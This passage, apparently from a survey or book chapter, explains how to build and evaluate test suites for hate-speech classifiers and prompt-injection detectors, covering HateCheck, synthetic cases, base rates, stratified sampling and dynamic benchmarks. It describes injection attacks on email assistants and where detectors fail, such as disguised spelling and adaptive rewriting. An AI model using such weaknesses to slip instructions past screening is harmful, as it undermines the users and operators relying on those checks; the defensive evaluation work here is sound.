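Templates produce plain sentences, and Jin and colleagues complain that HateCheck's cases don't sound like online posts. They also complain that its templates treat all groups alike, although real abuse of immigrants often concerns crime and real abuse of trans people often concerns sexuality. They asked GPT-3.5 to write new cases for all of HateCheck's tests except the five on spelling, aiming for 40 messages for each combination of test and group. Some prompts contained only the test's definition, while others added an example from HateCheck or a list of slurs.

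A language model doesn't always write what it was asked for, so Jin and colleagues checked its output with a second model trained on natural language inference. For each test, they wrote statements that a valid case should support or contradict. For instance, a case of negated hate first had to support the statement "That text contains a negation." A script then deleted the negation words, and the remaining text had to count as hate speech against the group. This tests the contrast that the case is supposed to contain. The filter removed 1,143 of 5,874 candidates, or 19%, and left 4,731.

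Jin and colleagues report that crowd workers judged the remaining cases to be of high quality, and that the new suite revealed weaknesses in a strong classifier which HateCheck had missed. But some bad cases got through. They print the first example from each test without selection, and the one for reclaimed slurs is a sentence about being proud to be trans that contains no slur. The one for abuse of unprotected groups calls for the eradication of heterosexuals and has the label "non-hateful", even though HateCheck's definition protects people on the basis of sexual orientation. A classifier that correctly flagged this message would be marked wrong. The filtering model may have contributed to these errors, since it was trained on MNLI, the dataset from which the models tested by McCoy and colleagues had learned misleading shortcuts.

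Karbasizadeh, Faghih and Golshanrad (2024), in *Effective Black Box Testing of Sentiment Analysis Classification Networks*, used a language model to fill gaps in an existing test set. They described each sentence by the emotion of its verb, adjective, adverb and noun. If each of these four features can have six values, there are $6^4 = 1{,}296$ possible combinations, too many to cover one by one. Covering every combination of two features takes much less:

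$$\binom{4}{2} \times 6^2 = 216$$

A sentence with all four features covers six of these 216 combinations. Karbasizadeh and colleagues looked for combinations missing from the test set, such as a sad verb with a joyful adverb, and asked Claude 3 Opus to write sentences containing them. The same calculation could help a suite like HateCheck add combinations of slurs, profanity and odd spelling without growing too large.

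Their labels are less convincing. Six emotion classifiers voted on each new sentence, with votes weighted by each classifier's accuracy on existing data (about 93%). When they added the new cases, the tested model's accuracy fell by an average of 6.5%, which they count as evidence that the tests find faults. But some of the drop may come from wrong labels, because the sentences were unusual by design and classifiers trained on ordinary tweets may all misread them in the same way. HateCheck used five people to label each case, which costs more but avoids this problem.

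A language model can also help with the earlier step of finding the edge cases. *Co-DETECT* (2025) describes a tool for people writing labelling instructions for a new task. The user supplies draft instructions and 500 to 1,000 real texts. GPT-4.1 labels each text, reports its confidence, and explains why any are doubtful. The tool groups similar explanations, and a second model, DeepSeek-R1, writes a general description of each group and suggests a rule for handling it. The user then accepts, edits or rejects the rules and runs the process again.

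Three people compared 41 sampled texts that the tool had found with its descriptions, and judged that 33 (80%) matched. This check doesn't measure how many edge cases the tool missed, and four of the ten people who tried the tool were worried about missed cases. Five of the ten had also co-written the paper. *Co-DETECT* doesn't write test cases, but its descriptions could add to a list of candidates like HateCheck's 59, provided that people still decide which ones belong in the suite.

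#### Other languages

*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the original suite to 34 functionalities and ten languages. According to *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023), native speakers with expertise in the language wrote the extended suite's 36,582 cases by hand. Each language has about as many cases as the English original. Writing new cases took more work than translating the English ones would have, but slurs, misspellings and words that merely resemble slurs rarely have exact equivalents in other languages.

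Some categories exist only because people mix languages. *HateCheckHIn* (2022), a suite for Hindi, takes 28 functionalities from HateCheck and adds six multilingual ones, which a translated copy of HateCheck would have lacked. Every model tested did very poorly on the multilingual cases.

### How a classifier can pass for the wrong reason

A suite can have correct labels and still be too easy if its attacks differ from its benign texts in some way unrelated to being an attack. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a dataset of prompt injections that stay inactive until a later event triggers them. In an early version, each attack was only the injected sentence, typically about 20 words, while the benign texts were whole documents, typically about 120 words. A classifier could be nearly perfect just by flagging short texts.

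They fixed this by inserting each injection into the middle of a benign document and using other, untouched documents as the benign cases. The injection still makes its host document about 20 words longer, but this is a weak clue when document lengths vary so much. A stricter design would replace a sentence of the host with an injection of equal length.

The same dataset repeated text across the training and test data. Szczepaniak and colleagues kept each attack and its paired variant on the same side of the split, but their generator reused sentences under different identifiers. The 2,002 test cases for ordinary injections, which take effect at once, contained only 927 different injected sentences, and every one of them also appeared in the training data, either whole or as part of a longer text. The researchers published no detection rates on those cases for the detectors they had retrained,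 because a high score could have come from memorization alone.

They also found that a detector can learn to react to the document around an injection. They continued training Prompt Guard 2, one of Meta's injection detectors, for three passes over the data. Between the first and third passes, its overall F1 rose from 93.4% to 94.1%, but its false-positive rate on ordinary Wikipedia text rose from 0% to 47%. That rate stayed at or below 3% on every other source. A developer who chose the version with the best F1 would have picked the one that flags almost half of the ordinary Wikipedia text. Benign cases therefore need categories as much as attacks do, and their source is a useful second label.

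#### Traces of the model that wrote the cases

Language models leave statistical patterns in their text, and a related model may recognise them. In the first run of BELLS-O, a small Mistral model scored about 97% on harmful content, well ahead of every other system. Waibl and colleagues were suspicious of this score because an uncensored variant of a Mistral model had written the synthetic cases. They had a model outside the group being tested paraphrase the 380 synthetic harmful requests. The small Mistral model's detection rate fell to 94%, and no other system's score changed much.

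Only the rewritten texts had changed, so they account for the whole three-point difference. If that run used the same 1,100 harmful requests as the finished set, about 33 verdicts were different, or nearly 9% of the 380 rewritten texts. The evidence is thin, because it comes from one early run of one model with a setup that the team later replaced, and Waibl and colleagues had no independent way to check whether the traces were gone. In the final version, 20 of 24 systems did slightly better on the synthetic cases than on the others, by a median of 2.8 points, but the Mistral models had no special advantage.

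In the finished set of requests, about a third of the harmful ones are synthetic, while people wrote or collected all 300 benign ones. Any sign that a language model wrote a text is therefore also a sign that the text is harmful. Paraphrasing with another language model may replace the first model's stylistic traits with those of the second. A simple solution is to produce the harmful and benign texts by the same method, as HateCheck does, so that style doesn't reveal which texts are harmful.

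### A small suite for a prompt-injection detector

HateCheck's steps work for other classifiers with a few additions. Take a hypothetical detector that screens incoming email for an AI assistant.

1. Define an attack and the text that the detector will see. In this suite, an email is an attack if it tries to make the assistant follow the sender's instructions instead of the user's, and the detector sees the email but not the user's request.
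2. Collect candidate categories from papers and from people who deal with the failures. Security staff know about the attacks, while office staff know which ordinary emails look like orders.
3. Drop candidates without a clear label. An email asking the assistant to add a meeting to the calendar may be exactly what the user wants, and nobody can tell from the email alone.
4. Sort the cases by either topic or technique, and record the other as a second label. This suite sorts by technique and records the attacker's goal, such as stealing files or making a payment.
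5. Write each attack together with a benign twin that differs as little as possible, and put both into the same surrounding email so that they have the same length and style.
6. Use templates and scripts to produce more pairs, keeping a record of which template each one came from.
7. Ask several people who didn't write the cases to label them. If they disagree about a case, remove it along with everything else from its template.
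8. Look for giveaways by training a very simple classifier on length alone, then on the source of the text. If either does clearly better than guessing, the suite needs repair.

These steps could lead to the following four categories.

| Category | Attack | Benign twin |
|---|---|---|
| Open order | The email orders the AI assistant to send company files to an outsider. | The email asks a named colleague to send the same files to the company's auditor. |
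| False authority | The sender poses as the assistant's operator and announces new rules for it. | The IT department announces new rules for staff in the same official tone. |
| Quotation | The email quotes an order to the assistant and tells it to carry the order out. | A security bulletin quotes the same order and warns staff about it. |
| Disguised spelling | A script replaces letters with digits in the open orders. | The same script alters the twins of the open orders. |

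The quotation category is the counterpart of HateCheck's counter-speech. The disguised category reuses the messages from the first category, so any difference in results between the two must come from the spelling. Ten templates per category and five attacker goals give 50 pairs per category and 400 texts in all. That is enough to show the method, though a later section covers how many cases a reliable rate requires.

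Suppose that the detector produces these results:

| Category | Attacks flagged | Twins flagged | Pairs with both verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open order | 49 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 43 of 50 |
| False authority | 47 of 50 | 31 of 50 | 17 of 50 |
| Quotation | 46 of 50 | 44 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Disguised spelling | 12 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 11 of 50 |

The detection rate for quotation is 92%, but the detector also flags 88% of the warnings, as the next column shows. It is probably responding to the quoted order and ignoring the text around it, much as Perspective did with quoted hate. Counting pairs reveals this problem, because a detector gets no credit for a pair if it gives both texts the same label.

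Disguised spelling causes the opposite problem. The detector misses 38 of the 50 attacks and flags only one of the harmless twins. It caught almost all of the same orders in normal spelling, so the developer could try correcting the spelling before running the detector. That wouldn't help with quotations, which require training examples where the same order appears once as a command and once as a warning.

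## The case for testing on real traffic

A category suite can show that a filter fails on negated hate, but not how often people post it, because the suite's builders choose how many cases each category gets. In HateCheck, 68.8% of the cases are hateful, compared with less than 1% on Twitter. The alternative is to hand-label a random sample of the texts a classifier processes in use and test the classifier on those. Each kind of attack then counts in proportion to how often it occurs.

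The wording in such a sample is also real. Invented sentences may be easier to classify than real posts, because their writers made them short and clear. HateCheck's cases average nine words, and none depends on a surrounding conversation. Invented sentences may also be harder, since suites concentrate on contrasts that could be rare in practice, and nobody can tell which without real posts for comparison. Röttger and colleagues accept part of this argument and describe HateCheck as a complement to test sets of real hate speech.

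### A random sample of tweets

Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, including HateCheck's lead author, made this comparison for hate speech in *HateDay* (2024). They started with all of the roughly 375 million tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022. After removing retweets, they drew 20,000 at random for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three annotators labelled each of the 240,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral, and a majority vote decided the final label. Offensive tweets contain insults, threats or swearing but don't attack anyone for belonging to a group. On average, only 0.7% of the tweets were hateful.

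Tonneau and colleagues then tested openly available hate-speech models, along with Perspective and two general language models. They measured average precision, the area under the curve of precision against detection rate. The mean across models and languages was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on HateDay. One English model from Facebook scored 98.7% on HateCheck and 4.2% on HateDay.

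Much of this gap could come from the different share of hateful texts in each dataset. Random scoring gives an average precision about equal to that share, which is 68.8% on HateCheck and 0.4% in HateDay's English sample. A hypothetical classifier that flags 90% of hateful texts and 5% of the rest on both would have a precision of 97.5% on HateCheck and 6.7% on the English tweets. The drop therefore doesn't prove that Facebook's model handles real tweets worse than invented ones, though it does show that the model would be a poor filter for Twitter.

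The ranking of the models also changed. Facebook's model beat Perspective on HateCheck, 98.7% to 95.1%, but Perspective led on the English tweets, 10.1% to 4.2%, a difference slightly larger than the margins of error. Rarity might contribute to this change too, because it makes the texts with the very highest scores matter more.

The errors are better evidence that the mix of texts matters. On average, 32.3% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample were offensive but not hateful. HateCheck tests for this, but only 65 of its 3,728 cases are abuse of individuals who aren't targeted as members of a group. On Twitter, there were between 2.5 and 19 offensive tweets for every hateful one, depending on the language. A developer who looked only at HateCheck's overall score would have little reason to work on this problem.

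Another difference is political hate, which made up as much as 66% of the hateful tweets in German. None of HateCheck's seven target groups is political, and its definition of a protected group doesn't cover political views. It labels "Death to all capitalists" as non-hateful, whereas HateDay gives "Greens are vermin" as an example of hate. A classifier would have trouble satisfying both, so some of the gap may come from different definitions. However, many of the neutral tweets with high scores quoted or mentioned somebody else's hate speech, a weakness HateCheck had already found.

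A random sample can also show how much work a filter would create, which a suite can't do without data on real traffic. Tonneau and colleagues calculated that catching more than 80% of hateful tweets with the best available model would require people to review at least 10% of all tweets, or 5.1 million a day in English. Reviewing 1% would catch only 20% to 40% of hateful tweets in most of the languages and countries. These results are for public models from 2024, and platforms may have better private ones.

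### Rarity and precision

The effect of rarity is the same for any classifier. If $\pi$ is the share of texts that are attacks, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose that one input in 1,000 is an attack, and that a detector catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of benign inputs. In a million inputs, it catches 950 of the 1,000 attacks and flags 9,990 of the 999,000 benign inputs, so only about 9% of its 10,940 flags are correct. On a test with a higher proportion of attacks, more of the same detector's flags would be correct.

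| Share of inputs that are attacks | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.0% |
| 1 in 10 | 91.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 49.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

A better detection rate barely improves precision when attacks are this rare. If the detector caught all 1,000 attacks, precision would rise only to 9.1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise precision to 49%.

Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, therefore argue that developers should judge prompt-injection detectors at very low false-positive rates. They consider a company that screens everything sent to its language model, including ordinary chatbot conversations. They treat these conversations as free of injections, because users have no reason to attack themselves, and so count any flag as a false alarm. They compare detectors at thresholds set to give false-positive rates from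 1% down to 0.05%. The table shows the detection rates of Meta's PromptGuard, the academic detector InjecGuard and the largest version of their own detector, also called PromptShield. The last column applies the precision formula to PromptShield, assuming one attack per 1,000 inputs.

| False-positive rate | PromptGuard | InjecGuard | PromptShield | PromptShield's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
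| 1% | 12.8% | 20.4% | 94.8% | 8.7% |
| 0.5% | 12.4% | 16.3% | 87.8% | 14.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 65.3% | 39.5% |
| 0.05% | 1.5% | 4.3% | 47.5% | 48.8% |

At the strictest threshold, PromptShield would miss more than half of the attacks and about half of its flags would be wrong, despite its near-perfect ROC-AUC of 0.998. ROC-AUC is also a poor guide for choosing between detectors. PromptGuard has a higher ROC-AUC than InjecGuard (0.874 versus 0.765), but InjecGuard catches more attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%.

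Even this test doesn't sample real traffic; Jacob and colleagues assembled it from public datasets. They also set the thresholds on the test texts, which they say they should have avoided. The test has about 24,000 texts, so a false-positive rate of 0.05% means at most 12 false alarms. False-positive rates on curated text also don't necessarily carry over to a product. For example, Shire and Kim (2026) warn in *PIDS-Bench* that the rates from their deliberately difficult benign texts are not estimates of rates in use.

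### Accuracy when successful attacks are rare

Precision at least shows the problem of rarity, which accuracy hides. In the Microsoft email challenge from the first section, described in *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), an entry succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the hostile email, the defence missed it, and the assistant then sent a specified message to a specified address. Very few entries met all these conditions, so a program that always predicts failure would be more than 99% accurate.

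A more useful program could score lower. One that identifies half of the successful attacks and wrongly predicts success for 1% of the other entries would have an accuracy of 98.6% in the first phase and 98.8% in the second, while the program that finds nothing scores 99.2% and 99.7%.

These figures are shares of attack attempts, and successful attacks would be a far smaller share of ordinary email. The success rate in the first phase was 0.814%, according to *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*. If one email in 1,000 were an attempt and attempts succeeded at that rate, a million emails would contain about eight successful attacks. The fall from the first phase to the second can't be attributed to a single change, because Abdelnabi and colleagues strengthened several defences at once and used only two of the original four scenarios.

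Contestants wrote the entries for prizes and knew how the defences worked, so the entries aren't real traffic, but they suggest how attacks by outsiders may differ from a tester's examples. One successful email read like a friendly reminder from a colleague, with an offer of pizza and beer. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran two versions of Microsoft's text classifier on 25,323 first-phase emails that had got the assistant to use its sending tool, and the classifiers caught 60.4% and 67.8%. A language model prompted to judge the same emails caught 99.4%.

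### What a random sample leaves out

Rarity is also the main objection to random samples. To find 50 cases of an attack category that makes up one input in 100,000, a tester would need to label about five million randomly sampled inputs. HateDay, which has 240,000 tweets with three labels each, would contain two or three such cases. Its Kenyan sample has only 31 hateful tweets of all kinds, too few to divide by target or form of expression. Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge that the small number of hateful tweets makes their results less certain.

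An attack that barely appears in last month's traffic can still be important, because attackers can try again and a successful method may be common next month. Fewer than 1% of the first-phase entries in the email challenge succeeded. But in the scenario where the assistant had to leak a figure from another email, 60% of the teams that attacked the text classifier with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant eventually got through. Across all scenarios, teams that beat the classifier failed an average of 89 times first.

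Real traffic also has no single mix of categories. In HateDay, 1.7% of tweets from India were hateful, compared with 0.2% from Kenya. Religious hate made up 41% of the hateful tweets from India and didn't appear in the Kenyan sample. A sample from one platform on one day may not represent traffic on another platform well, and a product that hasn't launched has no traffic to sample.

### Sampling some texts more heavily

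A tester can reduce the labelling cost by dividing the traffic into groups, called strata, using something known before labelling, such as the classifier's score, the language or a keyword. The tester then labels a larger share of the strata where attacks or errors seem likely, and corrects for this afterwards. If stratum $j$ contains $N_j$ of the $N$ texts, and the classifier's error rate on the labelled texts from it is $\hat{e}_j$, the estimated error rate for all traffic is

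$$\hat{e} = \sum_j \frac{N_j}{N}\,\hat{e}_j$$

For a detection rate, the tester makes the same correction twice. Let $a_j$ be the share of labelled texts in stratum $j$ that are attacks, and $c_j$ the share that are attacks and that the classifier flagged. Then

$$\hat{D} = \frac{\sum_j N_j c_j}{\sum_j N_j a_j}$$

Suppose a company has a million emails and enough money to label 5,000. If one email in 1,000 is an attack, a plain random sample would contain about five attacks, so the company instead groups the emails by the detector's score.

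| Stratum | Emails | Labelled | Attacks found | Emails represented by each label | Estimated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 1,000 | 90 | 10 | 900 |
| Just below the threshold | 40,000 | 2,000 | 4 | 20 | 80 |
| All others | 950,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 475 | 0 |

The detector flagged 90 of the 94 attacks found, or 95.7%, but this figure is too high because the company labelled a larger share of flagged emails than of unflagged ones. After weighting to correct for this, the estimate is 900 out of 980, or 91.8%.

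Published trials show that such methods can make estimates less variable. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a classifier that looks for paragraphs about wages, a rare topic in the bank's records. Taking 60 paragraphs from each of ten strata, instead of sampling at random, reduced the spread of the estimated detection rate from 0.034 to 0.014 and the spread of the precision estimate from 0.045 to 0.036. Both sampling methods gave correct estimates on average.

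Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, keep each stratum's share of the labels proportional to its size, but within each stratum they favour items the model is likely to have got wrong. They then weight each chosen item less the more likely it was to be chosen. On images of handwritten digits, where the model was wrong 0.99% of the time, 100 labels chosen this way gave a mean squared error about nine times smaller than 100 random ones. For a model of credit defaults that was wrong 18.9% of the time, the mean squared error was only 1.4 times smaller with 500 labels. None of their six datasets contains text, though the formulas are the same for text. They also warn that the method may not help if the strata are uninformative or the scores favour the wrong items.

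*Needle in a Haystack* (2020) proposes choosing examples to label in batches, so that each batch can guide the choice of the next. A poor first guess about where the errors are then does less harm, but working in batches takes more organisation than labelling everything at once.

Heavier sampling helps only if the tester has some idea where the missed attacks are. In the example, each labelled email in the last stratum represents 475 emails. If the company had found one attack there, the estimated number of attacks would have risen from 980 to 1,455, and the detection rate would have fallen from 91.8% to 61.9%. Attacks that the detector doesn't recognise at all tend to get low scores, so they end up in this stratum. Writing 50 examples of a particular kind of attack and running them through the detector would be a much easier way to find out whether it misses that kind.

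## Fixed suites against tests that keep changing

Fifty new examples of an attack make a good test as long as the detector's developers haven't seen them. Once the tester publishes them, developers can train on them, either on purpose or because they collect training data in bulk. Language also changes, and attackers learn what the detector misses. Critics of fixed suites conclude that a test has to keep changing too.

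*Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) describes how hate speech filters based on word lists go out of date as language changes, so that they miss new slurs and can flag harmless text. Test suites have a similar problem, since a classifier can pass one written with the slurs of 2020 and still miss this year's. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models on evolving hate speech and found that static and time-sensitive tests gave conflicting results for the same models. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a program that rewrote failed prompt injections until they worked, and found in *BrowseSafe++* that attackers who adapt also do better than fixed tests indicate.

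### Dynabench

The best-known alternative is to have people write test examples against a live model. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a website where a person types a text meant to fool the model and immediately sees its prediction. If the model gets it wrong, other people check the text, and the example counts only if it fools the model but not human readers. When a round has produced enough examples, the researchers train a stronger model on them, and the writers then try to fool that model.

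Kiela and colleagues were responding to how quickly models had saturated older benchmarks. GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, was meant to be too hard for the methods of the time, but models saturated it within a year. Dynabench took over an existing series of sentence-inference tests that people had written in this way. Models that scored above 90% on older inference datasets such as MNLI scored no higher than 50% on the second and third rounds of this series.

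### Four rounds of written hate speech

In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) ran a changing test for hate-speech classifiers. Over four months, 20 trained, paid annotators wrote 41,255 texts, 54% of them hateful. The target was always a RoBERTa model. The researchers trained it on about 469,000 texts from 11 public datasets for round 1, then added the texts from all earlier rounds to the training data before each later round.

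| Round | What the annotators did | Texts | Share that fooled the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrote whatever they thought would fool the model | 11,157 | 54.7% |
| 2 | Worked from a list of known weaknesses, and wrote half of the texts as small edits that reverse another text's label | 9,996 | 34.3% |
| 3 | Took ideas from real hateful posts, without using templates, and again wrote half as edits | 9,950 | 27.8% |
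| 4 | Did the same, with each annotator assigned one target group and looking for difficult harmless texts about it too | 10,152 | 27.7% |

Some of these changes fixed problems. In round 2, annotators found they could raise their success rate by reusing a sentence the model had misclassified and swapping in a different group's name. The next model learned such sentences easily, so Vidgen and colleagues banned them. They also noticed that a model did much better on texts by annotators whose work was in its training data than on texts by others. After that, about half of each test set came from annotators whose work was not in the training data.

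The share of texts that fooled the target model fell by half, but this is an imperfect measure of progress. In round 1, the annotators saw the model's predictions as they wrote every text. From round 2 on, they wrote the edits without seeing predictions, which should make those texts less likely to fool the model. But the annotators were also getting better at the job, so Vidgen and colleagues suspect that the figures understate the improvement.

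The total also combines two different trends, so a test that keeps changing needs separate scores for its categories just as much as a fixed one does. Between rounds 2 and 4, the error rate on harmless texts fell from 38.9% to 23.7%, while the error rate on hateful texts went from 29.7% to 31.7%. The model misclassified about 18% of threats in each of these rounds. It misclassified between 49% and 60% of texts supporting hateful groups, people or events, though there were only 207 such texts in all.

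To see whether the models had improved, Vidgen and colleagues held out a tenth of each round's texts as a test set and ran every target model on all four sets. The table gives the macro F1 scores.

| Model | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | Round 4 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target in round 1 | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| Target in round 2 | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| Target in round 3 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
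| Target in round 4 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

The top two rows are good evidence for the critics of fixed suites. Training on the texts from round 1 doubled the model's score on the round 1 test, from 44.8 to 90.2, but did not improve its score on the round 4 test. A team that stopped after round 1 would have thought it had nearly solved the problem. The texts from round 2 helped much more broadly. Those from round 3 added only about a point on the round 4 test, roughly as much as the score varies between training runs.

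Vidgen and colleagues also ran the models on HateCheck, where accuracy rose from 60% for the first target model to 95% for the last. They warn that this test isn't fully independent. The list of weaknesses that guided round 2 overlaps heavily with HateCheck, and 21 texts match HateCheck cases apart from capitals and punctuation. Vidgen also co-wrote HateCheck.

Annotators agreed less often on the harder texts, which made the gold labels less certain. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.82 for the original texts in round 2, 0.55 in round 3 and 0.52 in round 4. Experts decided the disputed cases, whereas HateCheck excluded them. Some of the errors in the later rounds may therefore be cases where reasonable people would agree with the model.

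### What happens when developers have seen the test

Vidgen and colleagues deliberately trained on their own test material. Outsiders usually don't know what data commercial guard models were trained on, so the obvious check is to compare the models' scores on public and new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) did this for ten openly available guard models with 1,445 prompts in 21 categories, of which 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new.

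Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B scored highest on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but got only 33.8% of the new ones right. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B dropped 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suggests that some models may have been trained on the public prompts, but acknowledges that the results can't prove it.

One reason they can't is that the two sets contain different shares of harmful prompts. By Young's totals, about 800 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmful (61.5%), compared with 135 of the 145 new ones (93.1%). If a model gets a share $b$ of benign prompts right and a share $h$ of harmful ones, and neither rate changes between the two sets, its accuracy still falls by

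$$(0.931 - 0.615)(b - h) \approx 0.316\,(b - h)$$

The last column below applies this to each model's overall rates.

| Model | Public prompts (%) | New prompts (%) | Gap (points) | Gap expected from the mix alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 57.2 | 2.9 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 45.6 | 4.4 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5 | 29.7 | 27.8 | 20.1 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 26.2 | 23.8 |
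| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 6.5 | 5.0 |

LlamaGuard-3-8B passes 97.3% of benign prompts but catches only 21.8% of harmful ones, so it does badly on any test made up almost entirely of harmful prompts. The proportion of harmful prompts explains nearly all of the gap between its scores on different tests, but hardly any of Qwen3Guard's gap, which must come from something about the prompts themselves.

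The gap could arise because the models memorised the public prompts or because the new prompts are harder, and the two sets do differ in kind. Many of the public prompts ask openly for something harmful. Most of the new ones present the request as business, research or a personal emergency, and some look harmless. One asks which household chemicals people should never mix, and another asks how a company would detect and counter a disinformation campaign. Almost all the errors in these prompts' categories count as missed harm, so Young apparently expected the guard models to block prompts like these. Many operators would want them allowed. The new set is also small, with only ten prompts in most categories.

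A cleaner experiment would use new prompts that match the public ones in topics, techniques and share of harmful requests. If a classifier still did much better on the public prompts, the gap would be much harder to explain without familiarity with them.

Young also recommends judging guard models mainly by how little their accuracy drops on new prompts. This is a poor criterion on its own, because a model that guesses at random would show no drop. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B has the smallest drop partly because its accuracy was low to begin with. Overall, it caught barely half of the harmful prompts and wrongly blocked about a third of the benign ones.

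#### Training on HateCheck on purpose

Experimenters control the training data, so an experiment can settle questions that a comparison of finished products can't. In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) trained each BERT model on one of two collections of labelled tweets and then on part of HateCheck. HateCheck's 29 functionalities fall into 11 classes, such as negation and slurs. The researchers held out one functionality, one target group or a whole class, depending on the run.

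Accuracy improved on held-out functionalities and even more on held-out groups. It fell slightly on held-out classes, but the drop could be due to chance. The models got significantly worse on ordinary tweets. What they learned from HateCheck apparently carried over to closely related tests and not much further. For example, a model trained on one kind of negation could handle another kind better than a model that had seen no negation tests.

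One tweet, a request for a scholarship with a space between all the letters, shows how the damage can happen. Before training on HateCheck, the model gave a 98.5% probability that the tweet was harmless, and afterwards 1.4%. Luz de Araujo and Roth explain that the cases in HateCheck's spelling tests are all hateful, so the model learned to treat odd spelling as a sign of hate, which is the kind of shortcut that suites are supposed to expose.

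A developer who trains on a public suite can raise the score on it while making the product worse. Testing on a random part of the suite that was kept secret wouldn't reveal this. When Luz de Araujo and Roth trained models on a random half of HateCheck and tested them on cases from the rest, the models did far better than those trained only on tweets, because both parts came from the same templates.

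#### An audit of overlapping text

Developers can also search their training data for test cases. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) did this in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* for their small guard model for Russian and English. They compared about 737,000 training texts with the cases in each benchmark they had scored, looking for exact copies and long shared runs of words. At least 27.1% of a Russian prompt-injection test overlapped with the training data, as did 21.3% of the prompts in Aegis-2.0, an English safety test, and 10.0% of the attacks in a benchmark called S-Eval.

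All of the overlap in S-Eval was in one category, whose attacks use public wrappers that also appear word for word in the training data. The model caught 99.6% of the attacks in this category. Its recall was 0.784 on the other 9,000 attacks, compared with 0.806 on the full set.

A category with a tenth of the cases can't move the overall rate much, so a drop of only 0.022 offers little reassurance. With recall of 0.784 on everything else, even a perfect score in that category would raise the total by only 0.1 × (1 − 0.784), or about 0.022, so the observed change is practically the largest possible. The 21-point gap between the category's rate and the rate for the rest is more informative. The audit doesn't show how much of that gap comes from familiarity, because this technique might also be easy to catch, and removing it changes the mix of attacks.

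The result for Aegis-2.0 is better evidence that copied text did little harm, because Oblakov and colleagues removed individual prompts rather than a whole category. F1 stayed at 0.823 after they removed the 199 exact matches, and fell to 0.809 under a much stricter rule that removed about a fifth of the prompts. The Russian injection test can't show whether copied text did harm, because the model missed only four of its 4,417 attacks and the score could hardly change.

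These small changes can be consistent with Liu's finding that PIGuard caught nearly all the injections in BIPIA, which was partly in its training data, and hardly any in AgentDojo, because the two comparisons test different things. Removing copied cases leaves others from the same source, with the same style and often the same templates. Moving to another benchmark removes the familiar style as well as the familiar texts, and may bring in harder attacks. A search for shared words can't detect familiarity with a style, and it can also miss copied content. An English translation of the Russian injection test showed an overlap of only 0.07%, even though both contain the same attacks.

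### Comparison over time

Fixed suites are still worth keeping, because only they allow a direct comparison over time. If the test changes each year and a classifier's score drops from 80% to 75%, the classifier may have got worse or the test may have got harder. Kiela and colleagues accept that this problem is probably the main obstacle to adopting changing tests, but reply that machine translation researchers already manage without comparing scores from different years' test sets.

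They also advise keeping old tests and evaluating on every round, along with any good static test set, perhaps giving recent rounds more weight. Otherwise writers may concentrate on a new weakness while the model forgets how to handle an old one. Something like this happened to Vidgen and colleagues after round 1, when the retrained model did worse than its predecessor on HateCheck's harmless cases. They could detect the drop only because HateCheck had stayed the same.

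Most of the evidence that their rounds improved the models comes from the saved test sets and HateCheck, which are both fixed. HateCheck also lets readers compare the final model's 95% with Perspective's 77% from 2020, even after Perspective closes.

One remedy is to keep old models available and run them on each new test. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes an addition to Dynabench that does this. Developers upload their models, and the platform scores them in the cloud. This works well for research models, but a company that sells a filter as an online service may change it without notice and has little reason to keep old versions running for testers.

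Tests that keep changing have other drawbacks. Kiela and colleagues estimate that creating and checking an example cost about $1.00 in the sentence-inference series they took over, compared with $0.64 for MNLI, and they expect the cost to rise as models get harder to fool. The results also depend on which model the annotators were trying to fool. The round 1 test, for example, is especially hard for the round 1 target because its texts were written to fool that model. Using several different models as targets helps, but Kiela and colleagues admit they can't guarantee that it will work for models that don't exist yet.

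### A public part and a private part

A suite can combine the two approaches by having a public part that never changes and a private part that its makers renew. Anyone can run the public part, check its gold labels and compare the results with older ones. The private part measures how well a classifier does on cases its developers haven't seen.

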